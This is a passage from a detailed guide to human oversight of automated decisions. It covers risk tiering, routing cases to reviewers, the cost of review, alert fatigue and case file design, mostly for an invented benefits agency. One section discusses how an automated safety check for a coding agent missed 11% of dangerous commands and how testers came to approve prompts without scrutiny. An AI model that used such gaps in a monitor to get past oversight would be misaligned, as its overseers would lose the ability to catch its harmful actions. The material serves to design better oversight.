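Making influence a separate axis is useful because the team has to ask what the person adds. But influence is easy to confuse with consequence. In one scenario, a system automates appointment scheduling in a clinic, and staff step in when something looks wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate its influence as medium because it makes no safety-critical decisions, which is a point about consequence. The system sets the appointments, so its influence is arguably high. Rating it that way would move the system from low-medium to medium risk, and might mean that a person has to approve every appointment.

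### When the arithmetic misleads

For the consequence axis, Kandikatla and Radeljić consider severity, probability and how easily someone could detect the error before it does harm, but they give no formula for combining the three. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product or process can fail, engineers traditionally rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They then multiply the three ratings and rank failures by the result.

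Suppose a benefits system very rarely terminates payments to a household with no other income. A team rates this 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which gives 10 × 1 × 3 = 30. Payments that arrive a few days late get 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, so they rank higher.

This could be the right order, but the product of the ratings is no evidence for it. The ratings are ordinal, so a 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could label the worst severity 100 instead of 10 and the severity ratings would stay in the same order, but the termination would then score 300 and rank first. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, the team can't use it to decide where to send its reviewers.

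The detection rating has another problem when it is used to decide how much review a decision needs. If the team rates errors as easy to detect because reviewers currently check every file, that kind of decision falls to a lower tier and loses those reviewers. The team should therefore rate detection as if there were no review. Canada's deduction for mitigation can have the same problem if a department counts safeguards that it would drop at the lower level.

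Risk matrices avoid multiplying arbitrary numbers, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that they can rank risks worse than chance. The proof uses a matrix with two categories of frequency and two of severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 counts as low. The matrix rates a risk as low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if one is low and the other high. The true risk is frequency times severity.

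Suppose that severe failures are rarer, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. Three failures on that line come out like this:

| Severity | Frequency | True risk | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |

The failure that the matrix rates lowest is the largest risk, and the same reversal affects every low and medium rating on this line. A failure on the line gets a low rating only if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, and in that range the true risk is always above 0.125. Every failure on the line with a medium rating has a true risk below 0.125. A team that used the matrix to compare a medium with a low would therefore be wrong every time, which is worse than guessing at random and being right half the time.

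The condition that severe failures are rarer is often met, since organisations usually work hardest to prevent the worst ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the reversal in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order. The reversal appeared only after the researchers added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Cox's result shows that a matrix can be worse than guessing, but it doesn't mean that most are.

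Poor resolution is probably the more frequent problem. In the transfusion data, the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Better colouring of the cells only partly fixes a risk matrix, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Combinations of probability and impact with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, but cell edges are straight. If a high-risk cell shared an edge with a low-risk cell, the curve through the middle of that edge would leave part of the low-risk cell above it and part of the high-risk cell below it. Some risks rated low would be larger than some rated high, so a consistent matrix needs at least one category between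 low and high.

Two further consistency conditions leave only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix. The cell with the highest probability and severity is high, and every cell in the lowest probability row or the lowest severity column is low. A severe but improbable failure therefore gets a low rating even in a logically sound matrix, so if the team wants to protect people from such failures, it needs a rule outside the matrix.

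### Expected loss with a severity floor

The team can compare kinds of decision more reliably by estimating each kind's expected yearly loss in natural units, such as dollars or weeks without income. To do this, it multiplies the number of decisions a year by the share that go wrong and by the average loss per error. Multiplying them makes sense because all three are quantities on real scales.

The two earlier failures can be compared by expected loss, using invented figures. If two households a year wrongly lose their payments and each loses $20,000 through debt and a forced move, the expected loss is $40,000. If 100 late payments cost claimants $60 each in fees and lost time, the expected loss is $6,000. The terminations now rank well ahead. The estimates may be rough, but anyone who disagrees can identify which number is wrong, which is difficult with a severity rating of 10.

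Some harms are hard to express in dollars. The team can list them separately, for example as "five households went a month without income", instead of making up a dollar value.

Ranking by expected loss can still put a decision with a rare but catastrophic outcome at the bottom. If the wrongful termination happened once in 20 years, its expected loss would be $1,000 a year, less than that of the late payments. A severity floor prevents this by listing outcomes, such as the loss of someone's only income, that put a decision in the top tier however unlikely they are. The team then gives each kind of decision the higher of the tiers set by its expected loss and by the floor.

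If the goal is to minimise total harm, a floor could waste reviewers' time, because the hours spent on very rare terminations might prevent more loss if spent on common underpayments. This objection is fair when the probabilities are well known, but they rarely are for a new system, since a failure that happens once in 20 years probably won't appear in a year of test data. People also disagree morally about whether many small losses can add up to one ruined household. A floor makes sense to those who think they can't, or who don't trust the probability estimates.

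However, the floor should depend only on outcomes that follow directly from the error or that have happened before. A late payment could conceivably lead to an eviction, and if the team goes by the worst imaginable chain of events, every decision ends up in the top tier.

### Who does the scoring

Different people can give the same decision very different ratings. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of risk matrices, and Cox notes that users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. So several people should score each kind of decision independently and write down their reasons before discussing them. At a benefits agency, the raters could be a claims officer, someone who handles appeals and an outside adviser who works with claimants.

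The team should keep each person's score, because an average hides disagreement. If one person rates a decision low and another rates it high, they have often assumed different facts, such as whether payments continue during an appeal. The team can check those facts. If the two still disagree once they have the same facts, the higher tier is the safer choice until there is evidence from real cases.

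Independent scoring does little to correct a bias that all the scorers share, and the most obvious such bias comes from working for an organisation that wants the system. Under Canada's directive, the senior official responsible for the programme that uses the system is also responsible for completing the assessment. That official may have promised savings or shorter queues, and a system assessed at a lower level has fewer requirements to meet.

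According to the Government of Canada (2025), projects at Level II or above must publish a peer review, which includes a check of the assessment itself. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer reviewers should disclose conflicts of interest. Level I projects need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its own system at Level I avoids the outside review that might have caught the error.

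The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance claims tool show a raw score of 30, which would be 18% of the current maximum. That score put the tool at Level I. The rating may well be right, but the rules didn't require peer review by an outside expert to confirm it.

Departments must post their final results on a public website, where journalists and claimants' groups can question them. This offers some protection, but answers are hard to question without a standard for a good one. A witness who had worked on the directive said in testimony on openparliament.ca that people implementing it looked for the standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

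An organisation could fix much of this by checking low risk ratings before high ones, because a rating that is too low removes safeguards, while one that is too high mostly wastes staff time. The appeals body, or another office that gains nothing from the launch, could rescore a random sample of low-tier decisions and have the power to raise their ratings.

### The agency's tiers

Neither Canada's levels nor the EU's list would be enough for the invented benefits agency. Canada's assessment gives a whole system one level. At Level II, the agency could let software make all 10,000 weekly decisions, and at Level III a person would have to make the final decision on every one of them, including changes of a few dollars. The agency needs a ranking within the system, so it sorts decisions by their outcome for the claimant. The weekly numbers are invented:

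| Tier | Kinds of decision | Per week | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small, reversible changes, such as an adjustment of a few dollars | 8,000 | Small loss that the next payment can correct |
| Medium | Reductions | 1,600 | Real loss of income, though some payment continues |
| High | Refusals and terminations | 400 | Possible loss of the only income, so the severity floor applies |

Software must be able to assign each decision to a tier without knowing whether the decision is correct. "Wrongful reductions" would be useless as a tier because the purpose of the review is to find them. The agency also has to decide what counts as a reduction. A new claimant who gets much less than their declared income justifies has lost as much as someone whose existing payment falls, so the agency puts such awards in the medium tier.

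The missing-document default from the inventory belongs in the high tier because it closes the claim, which leaves the claimant with nothing. A step that feeds several kinds of decision takes the highest tier among them. Policy retrieval is therefore in the high tier too, but the policy officer still only has to check each new document once, rather than review 10,000 retrievals a week.

The 400 high-tier decisions are only 4% of the total, so prior review of all of them looks manageable. The workload grows if the agency follows the EDPS checklist, which calls for more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal effects, such as the withdrawal of funds. Two reviewers for each refusal or termination means 800 reviews a week. If the agency applies the same rule to reductions, which also withdraw funds, the total rises to 4,000.

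If most decisions had landed in the high tier, the agency should have questioned the automation before hiring more reviewers. The EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and Nakrani sees a large share of orange cases as a sign that the system may not be ready to act alone.

The tiers also need regular review. Canada requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests doing so more often for Levels III and IV. The agency should review its low tier as often as its high tier, because if the limit for a "small" change rises from $10 to $100, thousands of decisions could move from the medium tier to the low tier without anyone having judged them less harmful.

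## Choosing which cases a person sees

Routing is the rule that sends an individual case to a person or lets it pass. For many cases, the risk tier already determines the routing. The invented benefits agency reviews all 400 weekly refusals and terminations before they take effect, but it cannot do the same for 8,000 small adjustments. Checking all 1,600 weekly reductions at 15 minutes each would take 400 hours, but a wrong reduction costs someone part of their income. The agency therefore needs a way to pick out the reductions most worth a reviewer's time.

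### Fixed rules

A fixed rule sends a case to a reviewer based on a fact about the case. For example, the agency could have a person review a reduction if two income records conflict, or if the policy behind it changed in the past month. Anyone can check whether the software followed the rule, and a claimant's lawyer can argue about whether the rule is good. The rule about recent policy changes sends a case to a reviewer even when the software applies an outdated policy and reports full confidence in the result.

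But rules only cover problems somebody has thought of, and they can flag many correct decisions along with the wrong ones. If 500 reductions meet a rule and ten of them are wrong, reviewers spend 125 hours looking for ten errors. A score that ranks the 500 would help.

### Confidence thresholds

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. The simplest way to use it is to let cases above a threshold pass and send the rest to a person. This works best when the score is calibrated, meaning that cases scored 90% are right 90% of the time. With a threshold of 95%, the agency then knows that about one in twenty of the claims that only just pass is wrong, whereas with an uncalibrated score it could be one in five.

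To calibrate a score, a team needs past cases with known answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) calibrated scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it whether each of about 42,000 statements was true and recorded how much probability it gave to the word "true" rather than "false". They sorted the results into 200 bins and replaced each raw score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

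A score can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that recalibrating scores can greatly change the effect of a fixed threshold even when the cases stay in the same order. If a supplier's update turns every 96% into 92%, an agency that reviews claims scoring below 95% has extra claims to review, although those claims are no riskier than before. Routing the lowest-scoring 5% to review instead would keep the workload steady, but the agency wouldn't notice if the whole batch became riskier.

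The score also has to cover the whole decision. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that high confidence in one piece of a document doesn't carry over to the facts that depend on it. If software assigns 98% confidence to each of five figures on a payslip, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only about 90%.

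### The trade-off between coverage and error

A selective prediction system answers some cases and declines the others. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when rejecting a case is better than risking an error. The system's coverage is the share of cases it decides by itself, and its selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if all errors count equally. Raising the threshold for answering lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate too, although Lonkar notes that nothing guarantees this.

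*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the trade-off in language models that moderate online content. Qwen2.5-32B got 13.6% of a random half of the items wrong, but only 4.4% of the half it was most confident about. The error rate in the other half was therefore about 23%, so reviewers given that half would see much harder cases than average. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, from 46.4% to 33.2%, but a model that gets a third of its most confident answers wrong shouldn't decide any cases alone, whatever the threshold.

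Lonkar recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it once on a second, unused set. If no threshold keeps both the error rate and the number of reviews within their limits, the system isn't fit to decide without a person. The team must not relax the limits after seeing the test results.

### What routing achieved in experiments

Routing can only help if people do better than the system on the cases they get. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. The majority vote of people working without AI help, with an average of 5.5 raters per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

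Jain and colleagues then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, and accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%. The gain is statistically significant but small, about 30 sentences in 1,918. It may also be slightly overstated, because they chose a threshold that performed well on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

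Agarwal and colleagues found something similar with different people and a different design. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's calibrated assessment every time. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they did worse than if they had just followed it, and they spent up to 40% less time on the statement. The researchers used these results to design several policies and tried them on new participants:

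| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI help | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI help | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its assessment | 74.9% |

Almost all of the benefit came from deciding who handled which statement. But Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would send far fewer statements to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. Their participants were members of the public checking facts from Wikipedia. A claims officer who can ring an employer has information that even a better model lacks, so choosing which cases go to a person should stay useful for longer in claims work.

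The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

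According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0 in the other group, with 44.2% less reading work and no significant increase in false positives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were also 12% less common, though that difference was not statistically significant. The radiologists also had the software's support while reading, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of that support. Every examination still had at least one human reader, which is much more cautious than letting high-confidence cases pass without human review.

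### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold ignores how good the reviewer is, even though a case that is hard for the software can be harder still for a person. Learning to defer addresses this by training a model, often called a gate, to predict whether the human or the system is more likely to be right. During training, the gate incurs a penalty whenever the one it picks is wrong. At the benefits agency, it might learn that officers are good at unusual tenancy agreements but poor at long calculations of self-employed income, and send them more of the tenancy cases.

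This needs past cases for which the team knows both the right answer and what a reviewer decided, and few organisations have many of those. The reviewers also have to stay roughly as good as they were in the data. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods treat human accuracy as constant. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. Their gate also considers how many cases the person has already handled, and it beat earlier methods on four sets of images. However, they simulated the reviewers, using a curve in which accuracy rises as people warm up and falls as they tire. The method works if real people tire in roughly that way, which the researchers didn't test.

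Most methods that account for reviewers' workload limits learn their rules from a fixed set of past cases, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns its rule while the system runs. The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the first few answers reviewed at some confidence level happen to be right, the system stops sending such cases and gets no further reviews to show that those early results overstated its accuracy. The algorithm therefore assumes the worst plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in. An agency can get the same protection by auditing a sample of the cases that the system didn't send to an expert.

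### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any model and gives a mathematical guarantee about a set of possible answers. Say the agency has 999 past claims with known outcomes. It scores the model's error on each claim, for example as one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For a 90% guarantee, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th, because the new claim brings the total to 1,000. If that score is 0.7, the agency keeps every answer for the new claim to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3.

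A claim that the model rates as 95% "eligible" and 5% "not eligible" keeps one answer, so the software can decide it. A claim with 60% and 40% keeps both answers and goes to a person. The guarantee is that the kept set will contain the correct answer for at least 90% of claims on average. (Researchers call this coverage as well, which is confusing because it has nothing to do with the share of cases that a system decides by itself.)

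The guarantee limits the average error rate across all claims, but the rate among unreviewed claims can be higher. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 claims keep one answer and 400 keep both. A set with both answers is never wrong, so all 100 permitted errors can fall among the 600 claims that nobody reviews, an error rate of about 17%. The method can also do much worse for one group of claimants than the average suggests. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives this warning about subgroups.

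The mathematics also requires old and new cases to be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as their joint distribution staying the same when they are reordered, so nothing about a claim should depend on whether it came before or after the calibration. A recession or a new claim form breaks this condition.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied models for chronic kidney disease to a new patient population. The models' prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients but did so for only 22% to 25%. One model's sets each contained a single answer, so a routing rule based on set size would have sent nobody to a doctor, although about three quarters of the answers were wrong.

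*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by less than 1% in some tasks and more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected changes in the data for all eight tasks but were almost no help in predicting which would fail badly. An agency that uses conformal prediction should therefore keep checking whether the guarantee still holds by comparing its prediction sets for recent claims with the true outcomes.

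### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

All of these methods depend on a score, and some errors get good scores. Saketos and colleagues had language models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. On a set of medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Below full agreement, accuracy barely varied with the score. Repeated answers can share the same faulty reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 separate doctors.

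Breast screening has the same problem. In a Norwegian study, the version of the software used in MASAI had given its top score to only 45% of the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. Some of the others may not have been visible to anyone, but radiologists who looked only at exams with the top score would have had no chance of finding them.

Unfamiliar cases are also difficult because a model's confidence score may not show that a document is unlike those it was trained on. A model trained only on monthly payslips may read a weekly one with high confidence and get someone's income wrong by a factor of about four. Fixed rules help, such as sending every new type of document to a person until the agency has checked a few dozen of that type. The agency has to look for the remaining errors by auditing cases that passed without review.

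### When a review pays

A review is worth doing if it prevents more harm than it causes and costs. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision and k the cost of one review. Review pays if

p × c × L > (1 − p) × w × L + k

Reviewing a case saves money when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected loss from overturning a correct decision plus the cost of the review. As an invented example, reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and overturn 2% of correct ones, each error loses £2,000, and a review costs £15. If p is the probability that the automated decision is wrong, review saves money when 1,200p > 40(1 − p) + 15, which is when p is above 4.4%.

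A review loses £5.40 at p = 4% and gains £131 at p = 15%, so routing matters a lot within a tier. If 1,000 decisions have an average error rate of 4%, reviewing all of them loses £5,400. If a score can pick out 100 of them with an error rate of 15%, reviewing only those gains £13,100.

Lonkar derives a similar rule, in which review is worthwhile if the system's chance of being right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review. Both versions imply that no single threshold suits every kind of decision. A review that catches 60% of errors saves at most £12 on a £20 loss, so a £15 review is not worthwhile even if the decision is certainly wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found the same pattern in an environmental case study. When a missed event cost 5 units, its method of passing cases to people was slightly more expensive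 than full automation (0.275 against 0.268 per case). When a missed event cost 100 units, the method was 78% cheaper than full automation. A simpler rule in the tradition of Chow beat the new method at the paper's main setting.

Some reviews aren't worthwhile even when the loss L is large. As L grows, the cost of the review becomes negligible, but the threshold only falls towards w / (c + w), which is 3.2% with these figures. Below that, reviewers introduce more errors than they remove.

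The agency can still justify reviewing all 400 refusals and terminations, even if most are correct. The formula assumes that a wrong overturn does as much harm as the original error, which is probably false for refusals, because paying someone a little too long is usually much less harmful than leaving them with no income. If a wrong overturn costs £200 and a wrong refusal £2,000, the threshold falls to 1.6%.

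The catch rate can also differ from case to case. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers to review from a set of 720, half of which were wrong. Ranking by risk alone selected almost only wrong answers, but a reviewer could correct only about 43 of them directly from the available evidence. Ranking by risk, ease of correction and severity selected just as many wrong answers, and a reviewer could correct about 102 of them this way.

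That is a large improvement, though Park and colleagues built the errors themselves and assumed how easy each type was to fix. But answers that overstated the scope of a claim were hard to correct, so the second method reviewed none of them, and the wrong answers it left unreviewed were more severe overall. An agency that ranked claims this way could fix typing errors in payslips while complicated wrongful terminations went out unreviewed. A top-tier case that a reviewer can't resolve should be escalated and keep its place in the queue.

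### Fitting the work to the staff

The formula treats each case separately, but reviewers' hours are limited. The agency's plan, again with invented figures, is this:

| Work | Cases a week | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of refusals and terminations | 400 | 30 | 200 |
| Audit of small changes | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Audit of reductions | 160 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 860 | | 290 |

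This gives each refusal one reviewer. Adding a second independent reviewer, as the EDPS checklist suggests for decisions with legal effects, would raise the total to 490 hours. If each person reviews for 25 hours a week and spends the rest on training and other work, twelve reviewers can supply 300 hours. That is enough only for one reviewer per refusal, but they would be busy for 97% of their review time. Fifteen reviewers would be busy for 77% of it.

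Waiting times differ far more than those percentages do. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer has one pile, cases arrive at random and some take longer than others. The mean wait, measured in average review times, is the share of time the reviewer is busy divided by the share they are idle. That is 29 review times at 97% (290/300) and 3.4 at 77%. An average review takes about 20 minutes, so a case would wait nearly ten hours at 97% and a little over one hour at 77%. A reviewer who is almost always busy has hardly any spare time to catch up after a few slow cases.

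Waits are much shorter with a shared queue than with separate ones, because a case waits only if all the reviewers are busy, and the first to finish takes it. The standard formula gives mean waits of 2.2 review times with twelve reviewers and 0.08 with fifteen. As spare time shrinks, though, waits rise at least as steeply as they do with separate queues, because a team with no spare time can't catch up either.

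These models assume that cases arrive steadily, but the agency's refusals arrive in a batch after each night's calculation. Reviewing a day's 80 refusals takes 40 hours of work, so even if all twelve reviewers start on them at once and leave the audits for later, they need more than three hours to finish. The agency has to hold its letters for that long.

Surges are harder to absorb. If the number of refusals doubles for one week, the work rises to 490 hours. Twelve reviewers would be 190 hours behind at the end of that week and, with 10 spare hours a week, would need 19 weeks to catch up. Fifteen reviewers would be 115 hours behind and would catch up in less than a week and a half. Nakrani advises calculating staff needs for such peaks before launch, because volume often rises when review matters most, such as when a fraud team is dealing with an attack.

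Saketos and colleagues found that as the queue grows, a router should lower the accuracy it requires before letting the system decide alone, because each extra review delays the cases behind it. In their simulations, rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow. But they assume that experts are always right and that the system is as accurate during a surge as at any other time. At a benefits agency, a sudden jump in refusals may be the first sign that the system is broken, and lowering the required accuracy would then let its errors through without review.

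A sensible compromise is to let the threshold move for reductions but keep it fixed for refusals. If refusals wait too long for review, the agency can hold the decisions and continue existing payments. It can also reasonably postpone audits for a few days, but not for the whole surge, since the audits would show whether something had gone wrong. In Nakrani's customer-support example, high-impact cases go to ordinary manual handling when the queue exceeds its time limit. That works only if someone outside the review team has time to handle them.

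### Alert fatigue and approval prompts

More reviews can also make each review worse, because people pay less attention when they see too many warnings and most are false alarms. This is called alert fatigue, and it lowers the catch rate in the formula. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the threshold rises from 4.4% to 12.5%, and a review at p = 15% gains £11 instead of £131.

AI coding agents provide unusually good data on this, because many of them ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are evidently willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge.

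Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check beats human approval. Still, such a large drop within a session fits alert fatigue well.

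Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore be weak evidence of trust, and tools should not treat it as permission to ask less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so users couldn't have made an informed choice.

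The obvious remedy is to ask people less often and about more important decisions. For example, the agency's agent for duplicate records could ask once per batch of deletions.

### AI models as first reviewers

An AI model can also read everything and pass a few cases to people. Anthropic's automated check does roughly this for its coding agent. It lets safe actions proceed, blocks risky ones, and goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. In an experiment, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison, a software developer, agreed that this was better than constant prompts but pointed out that the other 11% would still have gone ahead.

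Adding a human reviewer after the software check would have helped very little in that experiment, because testers refused only 6 commands that the software had allowed. Human second reviewers may still help elsewhere. The testers had lost interest in the prompts, while a rested reviewer with 20 flagged cases and a proper file works under very different conditions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

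How much this helps human reviewers depends on how rare errors are. Suppose 1,000 decisions contain 10 errors, and an AI reviewer flags 9 of them along with 5% of the correct decisions. People then see about 59 cases, of which 15% are wrong, compared with 1% of all decisions. That is well above the 4.4% at which review becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. But five out of six flags are still false alarms, so alert fatigue can return unless the team keeps the number of flags low.

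The AI reviewer should also differ from the system it checks. If both use the same model or the same outdated policy document, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and the reviewer will approve the system's errors with high confidence. Giving the reviewer its own access to the original documents probably helps more than asking the same model to check its work again.

If the agency used such a reader on its 1,600 weekly reductions, the same rates would produce about 94 flags, or 24 hours of work, bringing the total to 314 hours. Fifteen reviewers could handle this and would be busy 84% of the time, but twelve could not, because they have only 300 hours.

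## Presenting a case so that the reviewer can judge it

A case file is the evidence a reviewer sees for one decision. The agency routes 400 refusals and terminations a week to reviewers, who have about 30 minutes for each. If the file holds only the system's conclusion and a summary of the claim, a reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the summary, but not whether the summary is true.

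Lonkar lists what reviewers need when software reads financial documents. The list includes the exact text, its place on the page, any rule that converted the text into a figure, and the person or account the figure belongs to. No experiment backs the list, but most of it follows from what a reviewer has to check. For a benefits decision, the file should hold:

- **The proposed outcome**, with its effect on the claimant, such as "refuse, no payment on Friday".
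- **The rule**, with its version and the dates it was in force.
- **The source evidence**, with each figure next to the original text and a link to the page. If a payslip prints "1.250,00" and the file shows only 1.25, the reviewer can't tell that the software misread a European number format.
- **The link to the claimant**, meaning which details in each record match the claimant's and which don't.
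- **Conflicts and gaps**. A missing document is different from an illegible one, and a check that never ran should not look like a check that found nothing.
- **The reason for routing**. The EDPS gives income records that conflict with declared income as an example of a case that should go to a person. The file should then name the conflict, because "flagged for review" doesn't tell the reviewer where to look.
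- **The actions open to the reviewer**, such as confirming, correcting, asking the claimant or escalating, and the deadline for each.

The file should also require a reason for whichever action the reviewer takes. If only overturning a decision requires one, confirming it becomes the quickest way to finish. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, relays similar advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that "the system said so" doesn't count as a reason.

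### A refusal based on someone else's income

Suppose a claimant called Ana Novak works part-time at a bakery and declares $900 a month. The income limit for a single adult is $1,800. The matching software finds a tax record for an A. Novak who earns $3,100 a month and attaches it to the claim, and the overnight calculation proposes a refusal. Her invented file looks like this:

| Item | Entry | What the reviewer can infer |
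|---|---|---|
| Proposed outcome | Refuse, income above the limit | She would receive nothing |
| Rule | Limit of $1,800 a month, in force on the date of the claim | The software applied the right rule |
| Payslip | "Gross pay 900.00", page 1, bakery | It agrees with her declaration |
| Tax record | "3,100.00", freight company, read with 99% confidence | The software read the figure correctly |
| Conflict | Declared $900, tax record $3,100 | She has a second job, or something is wrong |
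| Link to the claimant | Surname, initial and year of birth match; day of birth and tax number don't | The record belongs to someone else |
| Reason for routing | Every refusal goes to a reviewer | Nothing about this claim |

Only the link to the claimant exposes the error. The rule and the arithmetic are correct, and the 99% describes only how well the software read the number, so it doesn't show whose number it is. The conflict between the two incomes could mislead a reviewer into thinking Novak had hidden a job. A designer might easily leave out the link because the matching software reported a match.

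The reviewer also needs to be able to take the right action. In the agency's inventory, a claims officer can stop a refusal, but only an income officer can change a match. The file should therefore let the claims officer hold the refusal and send the tax record back to the income officer. Once the income officer removes the record, the calculation runs again with $900 and Novak qualifies. If the claims officer could only approve or overturn the refusal, the stranger's income would stay attached to Novak's claim and might stop a later payment.

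### Keeping the file short

A complete file contains the decisive detail, but the reviewer still has to find it. A claim can easily run to 40 pages, while working memory holds only about four chunks of information (Sánchez). *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people judged better when someone directed their attention to a few relevant features.

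Extra material also takes time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that breast-screening readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. Some of that difference may be because difficult images get more prompts. At the agency, five extra minutes on each of 400 files would add 33 hours a week, more than one reviewer's entire 25 hours.

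A reasonable rule is to put an item on the first page only if an error in it would change the outcome. This rule excludes Novak's tenancy agreement, because her rent has no bearing on a refusal for excess income. The full record should stay one click away, since a short file can omit something important. Fixing the layout for each type of refusal is also safer than letting a language model choose the contents each time, because the team can then check once what reviewers will and won't see.

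### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who starts from the word "refuse" may read the rest of the file as support for it. The best-known experiment on this is from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly was:

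| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

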